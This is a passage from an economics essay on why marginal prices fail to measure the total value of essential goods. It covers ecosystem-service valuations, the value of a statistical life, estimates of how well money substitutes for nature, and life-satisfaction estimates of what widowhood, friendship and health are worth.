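In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith remarked that nothing is more useful than water, yet it buys almost nothing, while a diamond has hardly any use and buys a great deal. Economists in the 1870s explained that the price of water reflects what one more litre is worth to people who already have plenty and would use it to rinse a car or water a lawn. They pay the same low price for the litres that keep them alive, even though those are worth vastly more to them.

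People spend an amount on water equal to its price times the quantity they buy. The water's total value to them is roughly the area under the demand curve from the first litre to the last, and most of that area may lie at prices nobody has ever charged.

Suppose a household buys 100 litres of water a day at 1 cent each, for a daily bill of $1, and uses about 5 percent less when the price rises by 10 percent. A straight-line demand curve fits this behaviour, and on that curve the household stops buying water at 3 cents a litre and the total value of its 100 litres is $2 a day. A curve with a constant percentage response to price fits equally well. On this curve, an extra litre is worth $1 when the household has only 10 litres and $100 when it has only one. The litres beyond the tenth are worth $9 a day, those beyond the first are worth $99, and the total value of all 100 has no limit.

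(The area is only an approximation. It treats what people would pay as unaffected by how much money they have left, which is unrealistic when they are paying $100 for a litre of water.)

Something with a price near zero can thus have any total value. The philosopher Sagoff argues that markets already set efficient prices for most of what ecologists call ecosystem services, even when those services are "too cheap to meter" and the price is zero. Even if he is right, an efficient price of zero would not show that people could do without the services.

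### $33 trillion a year for the world's ecosystems

In 1997, Costanza, d'Arge and colleagues made the best-known attempt to put a monetary value on a good that nobody could do without. *The value of the world's ecosystem services and natural capital* estimated that nature provides services worth about $33 trillion a year. They divided the world into 16 types of ecosystem and considered 17 services, such as storm protection and erosion control. For each type, they took values per hectare from fewer than a hundred existing studies and multiplied them by the area. The open ocean, for example, came to $252 a hectare over 33.2 billion hectares, or about $8.4 trillion. Estuaries came to almost $23,000 a hectare but cover far less of the planet, so they added about $4.1 trillion.

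The team knew the estimate was rough. Zimmer (1998) reported in *Discover* that they had to use studies of a handful of swamps to represent all the swamps in the world, and Costanza told him it was "a back-of-the-envelope calculation".

The most quoted objection came from the economist Michael Toman. His reply, *Why not to calculate the value of the world's ecosystem services* (1998), called the figure "a serious underestimate of infinity". $33 trillion is far too low as an estimate of what people would lose if all ecosystems vanished, because no one would survive. If the figure is meant to measure something else, readers need to know what.

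*Putting a Price Tag on Nature*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, raised the same worry about a similar book, *Nature's Services*. It complained that several contributors gave totals that were large but far short of infinite, without saying what alternative they were comparing the present with. The review made an exception for the chapter on pollination, which compared crop yields with and without animal pollinators.

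*The value of ecosystem services* (Costanza, d'Arge and colleagues, 1998) replied to the authors' critics in the same journal issue. They agreed that there would be no human welfare without ecosystem services. But they argued that the same is true of labour, and that one could also call the value of agriculture infinite, since there would be no economy without it. Yet nobody objects when national accounts multiply the price of wheat by the size of the harvest. They had done the same for nature, assuming that, near present conditions, "the sum of the marginals equals the total". They said that valuing changes far from those conditions would require models of how the whole system adapts, including thresholds and irreversible damage.

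They also rejected an argument that the total could not exceed the world's gross national product. That product counts only what people buy and sell, and much of what ecosystems provide never reaches a market. (They did correct their figure for world GNP, from $18 trillion to about $25 trillion, after finding that they had used the number for 1987.)

This is a fair defence of the number as an accounting figure, but accepting it means accepting Toman's point, since an accounting figure isn't an estimate of what people would lose. Price times quantity can even rise when everyone becomes worse off. If σ between nature and other goods is 0.5 and half of nature disappears while everything else stays the same, the marginal value of what remains quadruples, so the accounting total doubles.

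The 2014 revision shows how much the total depends on the unit values. In *Changes in the global value of ecosystem services*, Costanza, de Groot and colleagues (2014) converted the old total to $46 trillion in 2007 dollars and recalculated it with newer studies. With the 1997 areas unchanged, the total rose to $145 trillion. When they allowed for changes in land use, it fell to $125 trillion. The estimated value of a hectare of coral reef rose from about $8,000 a year to $352,000, mainly because researchers had since studied its value for storm protection, erosion control and recreation. Individual reef estimates ranged from $37,000 to more than $2.1 million.

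Reefs also account for much of the loss that the 2014 paper attributes to land use change. Using the newer unit values, it estimates that loss at $20.2 trillion a year, of which $11.9 trillion comes from reefs shrinking from 62 million to 28 million hectares. The calculation gives every lost hectare the same value. If reefs are hard to replace, each of the last 28 million hectares would be worth much more than each of the first 34 million, but the method could not show this.

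The 2014 paper repeats the comparison with agriculture in reply to the objection that nature's value must be infinite. It also mentions a global simulation model that puts the value of ecosystem services at about 4.5 times gross world product, and it describes such models as the only way to assess more than marginal changes. Such a model can represent tipping points that a price list can't. But modellers have to choose the equations for conditions no one has observed, so they settle the identification problem by assumption.

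A participant in a 1998 workshop of ecologists and economists drew the more modest lesson in Times Higher Education that we should value the consequences of particular policies and not try to value the total. That is good advice for deciding whether to drain one marsh, but it doesn't help with a proxy that gives an official or a machine no reason to keep any marshes.

### The price of a small risk and the price of certain death

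The same gap between a small change and a total loss appears in how governments value safety. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying that year. On average, the added risk kills one of them, and together they are paid an extra $10 million. Economists call this amount the *value of a statistical life*. It is useful for deciding whether a crash barrier is worth its cost, because a barrier slightly reduces the risk to many people. But it does not imply that a worker would agree to die for $10 million.

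A simple model shows where the extrapolation fails. Let a woman's utility from lifetime wealth W be W/(W + k) if she lives and zero if she dies, with k about $111,000. (This ignores any wish to leave money to her children.) If she has $1 million, her utility is 0.9, and she would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for about $1,000. At that rate she would accept a 5 percent risk for $500,000, but she would actually require $1 million. For a 9 percent risk she would require $9 million instead of $900,000. No payment is enough for a 10 percent risk, because her utility stays below 1 however rich she becomes, so a 90 percent chance of surviving is worth less than the 0.9 she already has.

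The price of certain death also depends on who has to pay. She could offer at most the $1 million she owns to avoid it, and no sum would persuade her to accept it, so the $10 million figure matches neither price.

### What evidence about the far end would look like

Researchers can ask people about gambles in which they might lose the good altogether. Health researchers do this with the standard gamble, in which a patient chooses between living with a condition and taking a treatment that might cure or kill her. If she is indifferent when the chance of death is 20 percent, living with the condition is worth 0.8 on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. A researcher could replace the condition with a life without friends. This measures the total loss directly, without extending a curve. But it asks people to imagine a life they have never lived, and their answers mix how bad they think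 it would be with how much they dislike risk.

The gambles people accept give some evidence of how bad it would be to have none of a value. With logarithmic utility, a person would refuse even a one in a billion chance of having no friends, whatever the reward. People take jobs in distant cities where they know nobody, though perhaps because they are sure they will meet someone. If they are accepting a risk of having no friends, that outcome can't be infinitely bad for them. There might still be no reward that would compensate them for it, just as no sum would compensate the woman in the model for certain death, though she will risk death for $1,000.

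Large changes in the world are another source of evidence. *Nature as an Asset* notes that when a company clears a mangrove forest for shrimp farms, the neighbouring villages permanently lose their protection from storms. Researchers can compare these villages with ones that still have their mangroves, and the loss is real and close to complete. But a village hit by a storm can get food, building materials and loans from places that weren't hit. If every coast lost its mangroves at once, there would be fewer such places, so adding up the losses of single villages would understate the damage. Disasters also tend to destroy several goods together, so it is hard to tell which loss did the harm.

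Finally, researchers can ask people who have lost the good. Unlike shoppers, these people know what it is like to have none, but they may have adapted or lost other things at the same time. Researchers also can't interview those who didn't survive the loss.

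## Estimates of how far money can replace nature

Economists have estimated σ more often for nature than for any other good that nobody sells. One reason is that governments compare the costs and benefits of dams, roads and pollution rules. Drupp, Hänsel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Accounting for the increasing benefits from scarce ecosystems* that a benefit without a monetary value often counts as having no value. Researchers have therefore spent decades asking people what they would pay for cleaner rivers or more wildlife.

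The other reason is a long dispute about what one generation owes the next. *Weak sustainability* is the view that people may run down nature if they leave enough machines, buildings and knowledge in its place. *Strong sustainability* is the view that they must preserve some parts of nature because nothing else can do the same job. Robert Solow, the economist most closely linked with the weak view, wrote in 1974 that the world could in effect get along without natural resources if other inputs could easily replace them. The ecological economist Herman Daly thought other inputs could not easily replace them. He argued that when fish are scarce, the number of fish limits the catch, so more boats don't help. Neumayer (2025), in *Resources, the environment, and economic growth*, concludes that the debate depends on unfalsifiable beliefs about future substitution and technical progress.

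Solow and Daly were writing mainly about production. Cohen, Hepburn and Teytelboym (2019), in *Is Natural Capital Really Substitutable*, reviewed estimates of how well other inputs replace nature in production and found most of them unreliable. Their own evidence, from industrial energy and farmland, suggests low to moderate substitutability. The loss from omitting a value depends most on substitution in utility, meaning how much extra consumption would make up for having less nature.

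### What richer people would pay

Nobody can buy a private supply of clean city air, so rich and poor residents get roughly the same amount. This makes it possible to estimate σ from incomes. Let x be a person's income, all of which goes on ordinary goods, and y the fixed amount of nature. Under CES utility, what the person would pay for a little more nature is the marginal rate of substitution:

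WTP = (a/(1−a)) · (x/y)^(1/σ)

ln WTP = constant + (1/σ)(ln x − ln y)

With y fixed, 1 percent more income raises willingness to pay (WTP) by 1/σ percent, which economists call the *income elasticity of willingness to pay*. Someone who earns twice as much as another person would pay 41 percent more for the same improvement at σ = 2, twice as much at σ = 1 and four times as much at σ = 0.5.

*Limits to substitution between ecosystem services and manufactured goods* (Drupp 2016) collects income elasticities from 18 studies. They imply values of σ from 0.86 to 7.14, with an average of about 2.3. Only two are below 1. One, on air quality in Italy, is based on people's actual choices, and the other, on landscapes in Switzerland, is based on votes. Three survey studies of air quality imply values between 3.1 and 5. Felix Schläpfer, who worked on the Swiss study, has argued that the design of such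 surveys makes income seem to matter less than it does. If he is right, most published values of σ are too high.

*Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2023; final version 2025) is the largest collection. They screened more than 2,000 articles and kept 396 studies from 74 countries, with 735 pairs of average income and willingness to pay. The income elasticity was 0.59, which gives a σ of 1.70 (95 percent confidence interval for σ: 1.38 to 2.22). With few statistical controls, the elasticity drops to 0.38 and σ rises to 2.6. In the richest quarter of the sample, the elasticity is 1.91, which would put σ at about 0.5, but that estimate is very imprecise.

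This evidence comes from conditions close to the present, partly because the team kept only the smallest improvement when a study offered several sizes. The smallest was closest to what respondents had experienced. A constant σ of 1.70, combined with the weight of 0.1 on nature from Drupp's simulations, implies that people would keep 77 percent of their utility in a world without ecosystems, where nobody could survive.

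Drupp handles this by adding a subsistence minimum, as the Stone-Geary function does for food. He assumes people need 15 percent of today's ecosystem services to survive and that services shrink by 0.52 percent a year. Under these assumptions, σ starts at 2.0 and falls below 1 after 255 years, when about a quarter of today's services remain. The newer meta-analysis estimates that services are shrinking about twice as fast, which would roughly halve the time. The date also depends heavily on the assumed 15 percent.

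### Trees or cash

Drupp, Meya and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous Substitutability Preferences*, tried to measure σ directly. They asked more than 2,000 Germans to divide a budget between money and donations to plant trees. Each person did this 30 times, while the price of a tree relative to money varied about tenfold. People who switched more readily to whichever was cheaper had a higher σ. After dropping participants whose choices were inconsistent, careless or always for the same good, the team estimated σ for 1,428 people. The median was about 0.4, and roughly three quarters had a σ below 1.

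| Evidence | σ | How much lies below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 earlier studies | 0.86 to 7.14 | 2 of 18 |
| Global meta-analysis | 1.70 (1.38 to 2.22) | None of the interval |
| The same, by type of service | 1.15 to 2.3 | None of the central estimates |
| German experiment | Median 0.4 | About three quarters of people |

Some of the Germans chose with real money and others hypothetically, but the two groups had similar values of σ, so hypothetical choices alone don't explain the disagreement. *Complementarity Preferences*, a presentation by Drupp, Meya and colleagues (2026), reports the same median. It also describes a survey of more than 6,500 people in 12 countries about the Ocean Health Index, which averages ten goals, such as clean water and coastal protection, as if they were perfect substitutes. Respondents' tradeoffs imply that the goals have unequal weights and are only limited substitutes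 for each other.

The German experiment may not measure the σ that matters here, because a few euros and a few trees hardly change anyone's yearly income or the size of Germany's forests. Someone with CES preferences over total income and total forest would therefore value a tree at nearly the same number of euros in every round. She would give everything when trees cost less than that and nothing when they cost more, even if her σ were 0.4. People who always split the budget evenly may think it decent to give half and keep half. How people divide a small windfall is weak evidence of how well money could make up for a country having no forests.

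### A century of growing scarcity

Even a σ above 1 can change policy a great deal if nature shrinks while incomes grow. From the formula for willingness to pay, the value of a unit of nature rises each year by

(1/σ) × (growth of consumption − growth of nature)

In the global meta-analysis, income per head grows by 1.82 percent a year and ecosystem services shrink by 1.01 percent, so their growth rates differ by 2.83 percentage points. Suppose both trends last a century and a government discounts future benefits at 4 percent a year. The table shows how much weight the government should now give to losing, in 100 years, a piece of nature that would be worth $1 today.

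| σ | Yearly rise in nature's value | Present value of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0% | $0.02 |
| 1.70 | 1.7% | $0.10 |
| 1 | 2.8% | $0.31 |
| 0.5 | 5.7% | $5.26 |

At σ = 0.5, nature's value rises faster than discounting reduces it, so a loss in the distant future counts for more than the same loss today.

In 2008, Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson applied this effect to the dispute over how fast to cut emissions. The Stern Review had called for rapid cuts, and its critics replied that this conclusion depended on a very low discount rate. William Nordhaus had used a higher rate in DICE, his model of the climate and the economy, and recommended a gradual start. Sterner and Persson added to DICE a natural good that climate change damages, with σ = 0.5. They found that the good's rising scarcity could justify cuts about as strong as Stern's without his low discount rate.

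Sterner and Persson had no estimate behind their σ of 0.5. Drupp notes that almost all modelling studies of the time assumed a σ below 1, while almost all the empirical estimates were above it. But Sterner and Persson did argue, in a passage Drupp quotes, that nature provides many things and that those hardest to replace will come to dominate the total. Suppose one service has a σ of 2 and another a σ of 0.5, and both shrink to a tenth of their original level while consumption stays the same. The value of a remaining unit rises about threefold for the first service and a hundredfold for the second, a difference that an average σ would miss.

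Differences between people have a similar effect. If consumption doubles relative to nature, someone for whom 1/σ is 2 will pay four times as much as before for a little more nature. If 1/σ is instead 0.5 for half the population and 3.5 for the other half, the average 1/σ is still 2, but average willingness to pay rises more than sixfold.

The choice of σ also affects official accounts. The World Bank values the non-timber benefits of forests as if they would be worth the same in every future year. Allowing for growing scarcity would raise its figure by 40 percent on the meta-analysis's central estimate for forests, by 72 percent at σ = 1 and by around 280 percent at σ = 0.5. The 2024 proposal in *Science* by Drupp, Hänsel and their colleagues recommends that governments assume σ = 1 by default. They present this as a balance between indirect estimates, which imply a σ of about 1.25 to 2.5,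 and expert judgements as low as 0.5. That is a reasonable compromise for valuing gradual change, but σ = 1 is also the threshold at which the loss from having no nature at all becomes total, and the default was not chosen with that case in mind.

### Paying to keep and accepting to lose

Researchers can ask what someone would pay to keep a wetland, or what she would accept to let it go. Her income limits only the amount she would pay. Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that the two amounts can differ greatly, even for people with consistent preferences, if the good has poor substitutes. The table applies his point to a household that spends $1,000 a week and gives nature a weight of 0.1. Each cell shows the most the household would pay per week to prevent the loss, then the least it would accept per week as compensation for it.

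| σ | Half of nature lost | 90% of nature lost |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ | $56 and $56 | $100 and $100 |
| 2 | $64 and $66 | $146 and $158 |
| 1 | $74 and $80 | $226 and $292 |
| 0.5 | $100 and $125 | $500 and no amount |

Economists could use such gaps to estimate σ if low σ were their only cause, and Drupp suggests in a footnote that the gaps may provide some evidence about it. The rival explanation is *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. In experiments that Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published in 1990, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted about twice as much to give it up as others would pay for one. Mugs are easy to replace, so by Hanemann's argument there should be almost no gap.

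Jason Shogren and colleagues found support for Hanemann in 1994. In repeated auctions, the gap closed for sweets and mugs but persisted for food with a lower risk of poisoning, which has no close substitute. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell's 2002 review also found larger gaps for public goods than for ordinary ones. But the average ratio was about seven, which is far too large for CES preferences to explain unless the losses are enormous. Even at σ = 0.1, the household in the table would pay $18 to avoid losing a tenth of nature and accept $22 to allow it. Poor substitutes may therefore explain why the gap is wider for some goods than for others, but most of its size must come from something else, and little can be inferred about σ from a large gap alone.

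### People who refuse to trade

Clive Spash and Nick Hanley reported in 1995 that roughly a quarter of the people they surveyed about biodiversity refused to trade it for money, often because they thought that animals and plants have rights. Economists call such preferences *lexicographic* if a person ranks outcomes by nature alone and considers money only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. For someone with lexicographic preferences, no amount of money makes up for even a tiny loss of nature.

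Many economists suspect that these answers are protests. A respondent may distrust the government with the money, dislike the question or think that polluters should pay. Researchers usually try to identify protesters with follow-up questions and drop them from the average. If no amount of money would compensate some of them, dropping them makes nature look easier to replace than it is for the population as a whole.

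In experiments published in 2000, Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found that people who had called a value untradeable often agreed to trade it when the harm was small or unlikely enough. This is evidence against strictly lexicographic preferences, but not against essential attributes, because someone with σ at 1 or below would refuse any sum for the loss of all nature but would still sell a little of it for the right price. Refusing money for one tree is therefore very different from refusing it for the last forest, and surveys about modest projects mostly collect the first kind of refusal. Someone who believes that a species has rights may not be reporting a preference at all. She may think the species isn't hers to sell, even if she could easily live without it.

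### From forests to friendship

The income method works for nature because everyone in a place gets roughly the same amount whatever they earn. That is also true of some other values, such as a free press or the survival of a language, so researchers could estimate σ for these in the same way. But comparing what rich and poor people would pay for more friendship would not isolate σ, because people choose how much time to give it, and their income affects both their free time and where they live.

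It would be a mistake to apply the estimate of σ for nature to such goods, because even for trees and air quality alone, the estimate can be above or below 1 depending on the method. But the reason to distrust a high estimate from people who have plenty of the good probably still applies.

Of the meta-analysis's categories, spiritual and religious services, such as sacred groves, come closest to a non-material value. They have the lowest σ of any type of service, at 1.15, but the estimate is based on 57 observations and its 95 percent interval is about 0.8 to 2.0. Because that interval includes values on both sides of 1, the estimate doesn't establish whether such services are essential, even if σ is constant.

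## What life-satisfaction surveys say about relationships, health and income

In life-satisfaction surveys, respondents rate their lives, often on a scale from 0 to 10, and separately report their income, health, marital status and other circumstances. Researchers then work out how much extra income goes with the same difference in satisfaction as having a partner, for example, so respondents don't have to put a price on relationships themselves.

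They do this with a regression, which estimates how satisfaction differs with each circumstance when the others are equal. A very simple result might be

satisfaction = constant + 0.3 × ln(income) − 0.6 × (1 if the person has lost a partner, 0 if not)

To make up for the loss of a partner, extra income has to add 0.6 points to life satisfaction. The logarithm of income must therefore rise by 0.6/0.3 = 2, which means multiplying income by e², or about 7.4. Someone on £30,000 a year would need about £222,000 a year. She would pay much less to avoid the loss, at most about £26,000 a year, or 86 percent of her income, because dividing her income by 7.4 lowers her satisfaction by 0.6 points.

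### £170,000 a year for widowhood

Clark and Oswald (2002), in *A simple statistical method for measuring how life events affect happiness*, applied the method to the British Household Panel Survey, which interviewed about 7,500 people a year between 1991 and 1997. They measured well-being in two ways, with a 12-question scale of mental strain and with a single question about happiness. The table gives the monthly value of various changes. Average household income in the sample was just under £2,000 a month.

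| Change | Using mental strain | Using happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Single to married | Not significant | £6,000 |
| Married to widowed | −£7,000 | −£14,000 |
| Employed to unemployed | −£15,000 | −£23,000 |
| Excellent to good health | −£10,000 | −£12,000 |
| Excellent to fair health | −£32,000 | −£41,000 |

Over a year, the happiness column makes marriage worth about £70,000 and puts the cost of widowhood at about £170,000.

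Blanchflower and Oswald (2004), in *Well-being over time in Britain and the USA*, got similar results from the American General Social Survey, in which about 1,500 different people in most years from 1972 to 1998 rated themselves very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. They estimated that it would take about $100,000 a year to compensate someone for widowhood or separation, and about $60,000 a year to compensate a man for unemployment. They advise caution about the calculation, but suggest that the sums seem large to economists partly because economists are used to thinking that money provides most of people's well-being.

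The best-known figures for friendship come from *Putting a price tag on friends, relatives, and neighbours* (Powdthavee, 2008), which used the same British survey as Clark and Oswald. More frequent contact with friends, relatives and neighbours was worth up to £85,000 a year, but actual changes in income had very little effect on satisfaction.

These sums are many times most people's incomes, so they depend heavily on how the regression treats income. Clark and Oswald assumed that every extra pound adds the same amount of happiness. Taken literally, this implies that a household with £2,000 a month would pay £14,000 a month to avoid widowhood.

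In Blanchflower and Oswald's results, the income needed to compensate for widowhood depends heavily on how the regression treats income. In their straight-line regression, widowhood has a coefficient of −1.15 and each $1,000 of household income per head has a coefficient of 0.0137, so compensation is about $84,000 a year. They also ran a regression with the logarithm of income per head, which has a coefficient of about 0.223. If widowhood has the same effect there, compensation means multiplying income by about 170. A widow living on $20,000 a year would need a total of $104,000 under the straight-line regression and $3.4 million under the logarithmic one. Both regressions use the same survey, but hardly anyone in it has an income high enough to show which is right. Present tradeoffs are hard to apply to large losses for the same reason.

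### Why the values are so large

The method divides by the estimated effect of income, so if that estimate is too small, the method overstates the monetary value of everything else. This could happen for several reasons. People misreport their incomes, which weakens the measured link with satisfaction. They often earn more by working longer hours, which they may dislike. Money may also help people stay healthy or married, and a regression that holds health and marriage constant doesn't count those benefits as effects of income.

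People also compare their incomes with others'. Blanchflower and Oswald found that, among people with the same income, those in states with lower average incomes were happier. In British data on job satisfaction, Clark and Oswald couldn't reject the hypothesis that an equal percentage pay rise for everyone would leave nobody more satisfied. This doesn't invalidate the amount estimated to compensate one widow while her neighbours' incomes stay the same, but we can't conclude that paying every widow that amount would work equally well.

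Other errors make an effect look larger than it is. Happy people tend to earn more later, so part of the link between income and satisfaction runs from satisfaction to income. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) concludes that simple comparisons between richer and poorer people probably overstate the effect of income for this reason. The effect of marriage may also be overstated, since cheerful people may be more likely to marry. Clark and Oswald checked this by following the same individuals as their circumstances changed, and got similar results.

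Researchers can use lottery wins to separate cause from effect, because chance decides which players win. The discussion paper collects estimates of income's effect on life satisfaction from lotteries and other sources, all converted to a scale from 0 to 10. The next table applies some of them to a loss of 0.6 points.

| Source of the income effect | Coefficient on ln(income) | Income must be multiplied by | Most people would pay |
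|---|---|---|---|
| British adults followed from age 34 to 42 | 0.13 | 101 | 99% |
| Swedish lottery winners, long run | 0.35 to 0.50 | 5.6 to 3.3 | 82% to 70% |
| British lottery winners, short run | 1.7 | 1.4 | 30% |
| British survey of willingness to pay | 1.96 | 1.4 | 26% |

The loss is the same in every row, but the compensation ranges from about 1.4 to 101 times present income. The British lottery study covers small, self-reported wins and the Swedish study covers prizes above $100,000, neither of which is quite like a change in salary.

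Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini, who ran the Swedish study, found that the small effect of winning a large prize on life satisfaction lasted for over a decade, with no sign of fading. People getting used to being rich is therefore unlikely to fully explain the high values.

### The Treasury's price for a point of satisfaction

The British government uses much lower values. Under HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* (2021), officials count one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year as £13,000, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The guidance remains current. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Treasury would update it, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, referred to the 2021 document (Westminster Brief, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026). The Treasury's general manual for appraising public projects, *The Green Book 2026*, also lists personal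 well-being among the benefits that officials may count.

At £13,000 per point of life satisfaction, going from occasionally lonely to hardly ever lonely is worth £9,100 a year, and unemployment costs £5,980 a year on top of lost wages. Clark and Oswald's figures for unemployment are £180,000 to £276,000 a year, even before adjusting for inflation.

The Treasury's values are lower because it puts a lower price on each point of life satisfaction, not because it found that unemployment or loneliness hurts less. The lower end of its price range starts from the £70,158 that the government assigns to a year of life in full health. The Treasury assumes that people in good health rate their lives at 8 and that a life rated 1 is as bad as being dead, so a healthy year is worth 7 points and each point is worth £10,023. The upper end, £15,649, is average earnings of £30,673 divided by the coefficient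 of 1.96 from the willingness-to-pay survey.

Both ends therefore rest on what people say they would pay, for safety in one case and for satisfaction in the other. That makes sense for a government that wants to compare a youth club with a bypass on a consistent basis. The discussion paper lists consistency with existing values as one of its main criteria. It notes that a coefficient of 0.35, from the bottom of the Swedish range, would price one point of life satisfaction at about £80,000, more than the price of a year of healthy life. But because the Treasury chose its rate partly to agree with existing valuations, the rate is not independent evidence that those valuations are right.

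Under the fixed rate, a loss of 0.7 points for one person also counts the same as a loss of 0.1 points for each of seven people. If a proxy eliminated something that a few people depended on, their losses would get no extra weight for being large. For effects above about 0.5 points, the guidance suggests that analysts may also test a formula based on the logarithm of income, which gives large individual losses more weight.

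### Why these regressions can't show that money replaces friends

The regression at the start of this section adds the effect of income to the effect of having a partner, so it assumes that a given percentage rise in income brings the same extra satisfaction with or without a partner. This assumption, which economists call *separability*, may be false, because someone who has nobody to travel or eat with might get much less out of a higher income.

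Suppose that losing a partner lowers satisfaction by 0.6 points at a person's present income, and that the coefficient on ln(income) is 0.3 before the loss. The table shows what happens if the coefficient is lower afterwards.

| Coefficient after the loss | Income must be multiplied by | Most people would pay to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.4 | 86% |
| 0.15 | 55 | 86% |
| 0 | No amount is enough | 86% |

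The standard regression can represent only the top row. It estimates a single income effect for everyone, and most people in the sample may have partners, so its results would imply that money can make up for the loss even if the bottom row were true. The payment column doesn't help distinguish the rows, because it depends only on how people value money while they still have a partner.

To find out which row is right, researchers have to let the effect of income differ between people who have the other good and people who don't. In a regression, they do this by adding an *interaction*, a term that multiplies the two variables.

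### Money and illness

In a 2013 paper, Amy Finkelstein, Erzo Luttmer and Matthew Notowidigdo tested whether developing chronic diseases reduced the happiness of richer people more than that of poorer people. They used repeated survey interviews with older Americans and focused on those who had health insurance and were no longer working, so that falling ill would have little effect on what they could afford. They measured well-being by whether respondents said they had been happy much of the time during the past week.

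An increase of one standard deviation in the number of chronic diseases lowered the marginal utility of consumption, the benefit from a little more spending, by roughly 10 to 25 percent. This suggests that health and consumption are complements to some extent. If illness only lowers satisfaction by 0.6 points, and the coefficient on ln(income) stays at 0.3, income must be multiplied by 7.4 to compensate. If illness also cuts the coefficient by a fifth, to 0.24, income must be multiplied by 12. The difference is substantial, but it is far from showing that health is essential.

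Other studies differ on whether bad health makes extra money worth more or less. Kip Viscusi and William Evans found in 1990 that chemical workers expected extra income to be worth less to them after a serious job injury, but in 1991 they found no such change for minor injuries. Lee Lillard and Yoram Weiss inferred from the saving and spending of retired people that money is worth more in bad health. These results could all be true for different kinds of spending, since an ill person may get less from a foreign holiday and more from a taxi, a stairlift or a paid carer.

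### Balance between psychological needs

Kennon Sheldon and Christopher Niemiec tested something similar in 2006 without involving money. They started from a theory that people need autonomy, competence and close relationships. In four studies, people whose three needs were about equally satisfied reported higher well-being than people with the same total satisfaction spread less evenly. The result held when they followed people over time, used daily diaries or had other people rate the participants' well-being. Marina Milyavskaya and her colleagues later found that teenagers did better when their needs were satisfied to a similar degree at home, at school and with friends.

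Louis Tay and Ed Diener's 2011 study of 123 countries seems to point the other way. The needs it measured included food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy. Fulfilling any one of them was associated with higher well-being, and the size of the benefit was largely independent of whether people had fulfilled the others. For example, people with poor housing still benefited from having friends.

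The findings are compatible because balance can be beneficial even if the needs don't interact. A sum of square roots, like the town's, favours balance even though each need contributes separately. Sheldon and Niemiec's result is therefore evidence against a straight-line sum, but it doesn't show that close relationships are essential or even that the needs depend on one another. Tay and Diener tested for dependence more directly, but yes-or-no answers about needs provide little evidence of how the benefit of meeting one need changes as satisfaction of another gets close to zero.

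### Whether people choose what would satisfy them

A life-satisfaction regression might measure satisfaction perfectly and still get people's tradeoffs wrong if people also care about other things. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones tested this in 2012 by describing pairs of options and asking people which they would choose and which would give them higher well-being. One pair compared a well-paid job that left little time for sleep with a lower-paid job that left more. More people expected to be happier in the second job than said they would choose it. Overall, the two answers usually agreed. When they differed, people often cared about a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness or social status.

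For a 2014 paper, the same four economists surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospital training programmes they wanted to join. The students also predicted how happy and how satisfied with their lives they would be in each programme, and rated features such as its prestige. The economists used the predicted well-being to infer tradeoffs between features, and these differed substantially from the tradeoffs implied by the students' actual rankings. Predicted life satisfaction came closer to the rankings than predicted happiness did.

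If people give money more weight when they choose than it has in their satisfaction, this would help explain why the monetary values of relationships estimated from satisfaction surveys are higher than the amounts people say they would pay. It would not show which measure is better, because people may be wrong about what will satisfy them, or they may knowingly give up some satisfaction for something else. In the second case, life satisfaction is itself a proxy that omits some of what people value, and an official who maximized it would neglect those things.

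### A scale that ends at 0 and 10

Blanchflower and Oswald model a survey answer as true well-being converted by a function into one of the available answers, plus some error. If everyone uses the same function, stretching or squeezing the scale does little to distort the comparison between a partner and income, because it affects both in the same way. For example, an income that raises a widow's answer to that of a married person still does so if the answers between 6 and 8 are squeezed together.

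The way people use a survey's answer scale can make two goods look like partial substitutes even when they contribute separately to well-being. Suppose friendship and health each add 4 points to true well-being, whether or not the person has the other. Someone with neither is at 2, someone with one is at 6, and someone with both is at 10. If people with both answer 8 because they are reluctant to call their lives perfect, and everyone else answers accurately, friendship appears to add 4 points for ill people but only 2 for healthy ones.

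Crowding at the bottom of the scale has the opposite effect. Suppose true well-being is 8 with both health and friendship, 4 with one and 0 with neither, but people at 0 answer 2 because they can imagine something worse. Friendship then appears to add 4 points for healthy people but only 2 for ill people, so the two goods look like complements.

Finkelstein and her colleagues found that money seemed to matter more to healthy people. The scale's upper limit probably doesn't explain this, because healthy people are more likely to say they are already happy, which leaves less room for money to raise their answers. People also use scales differently. In a 2023 paper, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and two co-authors asked people to rate things that everyone should have rated the same. The ratings differed systematically between groups, and correcting for this changed some standard findings about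 well-being.

The lower end of the scale matters most for judging the loss of an entire value, and researchers know little about it. One British study estimated that people would be indifferent between living and dying at about 2, but its participants found the lowest answers hard to imagine. The Treasury uses 1 for this point. Either way, every condition worse than death has to fit into the bottom one or two points, so a survey could hardly distinguish a life slightly worse than death from one far worse.

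A person whose life satisfaction starts at 8 can lose at most 8 points. At the Treasury's fixed rate, that loss is worth £104,000 a year, less than Clark and Oswald's figure for widowhood alone. Under the guidance's logarithmic formula, someone on average earnings would need about £1.8 million a year to make up for it. Because the loss cannot exceed 8 points and the formula gives income the same positive effect after the loss as before it, the calculated compensation is always finite, even if the missing good is essential.

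## Evidence from people who have lost most of one good

Life-satisfaction surveys provide little evidence about very bad conditions, so health researchers describe a life in which one part of health is as bad as it can be and ask people how much they would give up to avoid it.

Many health studies use the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version rates each dimension from 1 (no problems) to 3 (extreme problems), and researchers write the five ratings as a row of digits. Someone with extreme pain and no other problem is in state 11131, and someone with extreme problems on every dimension is in state 33333.

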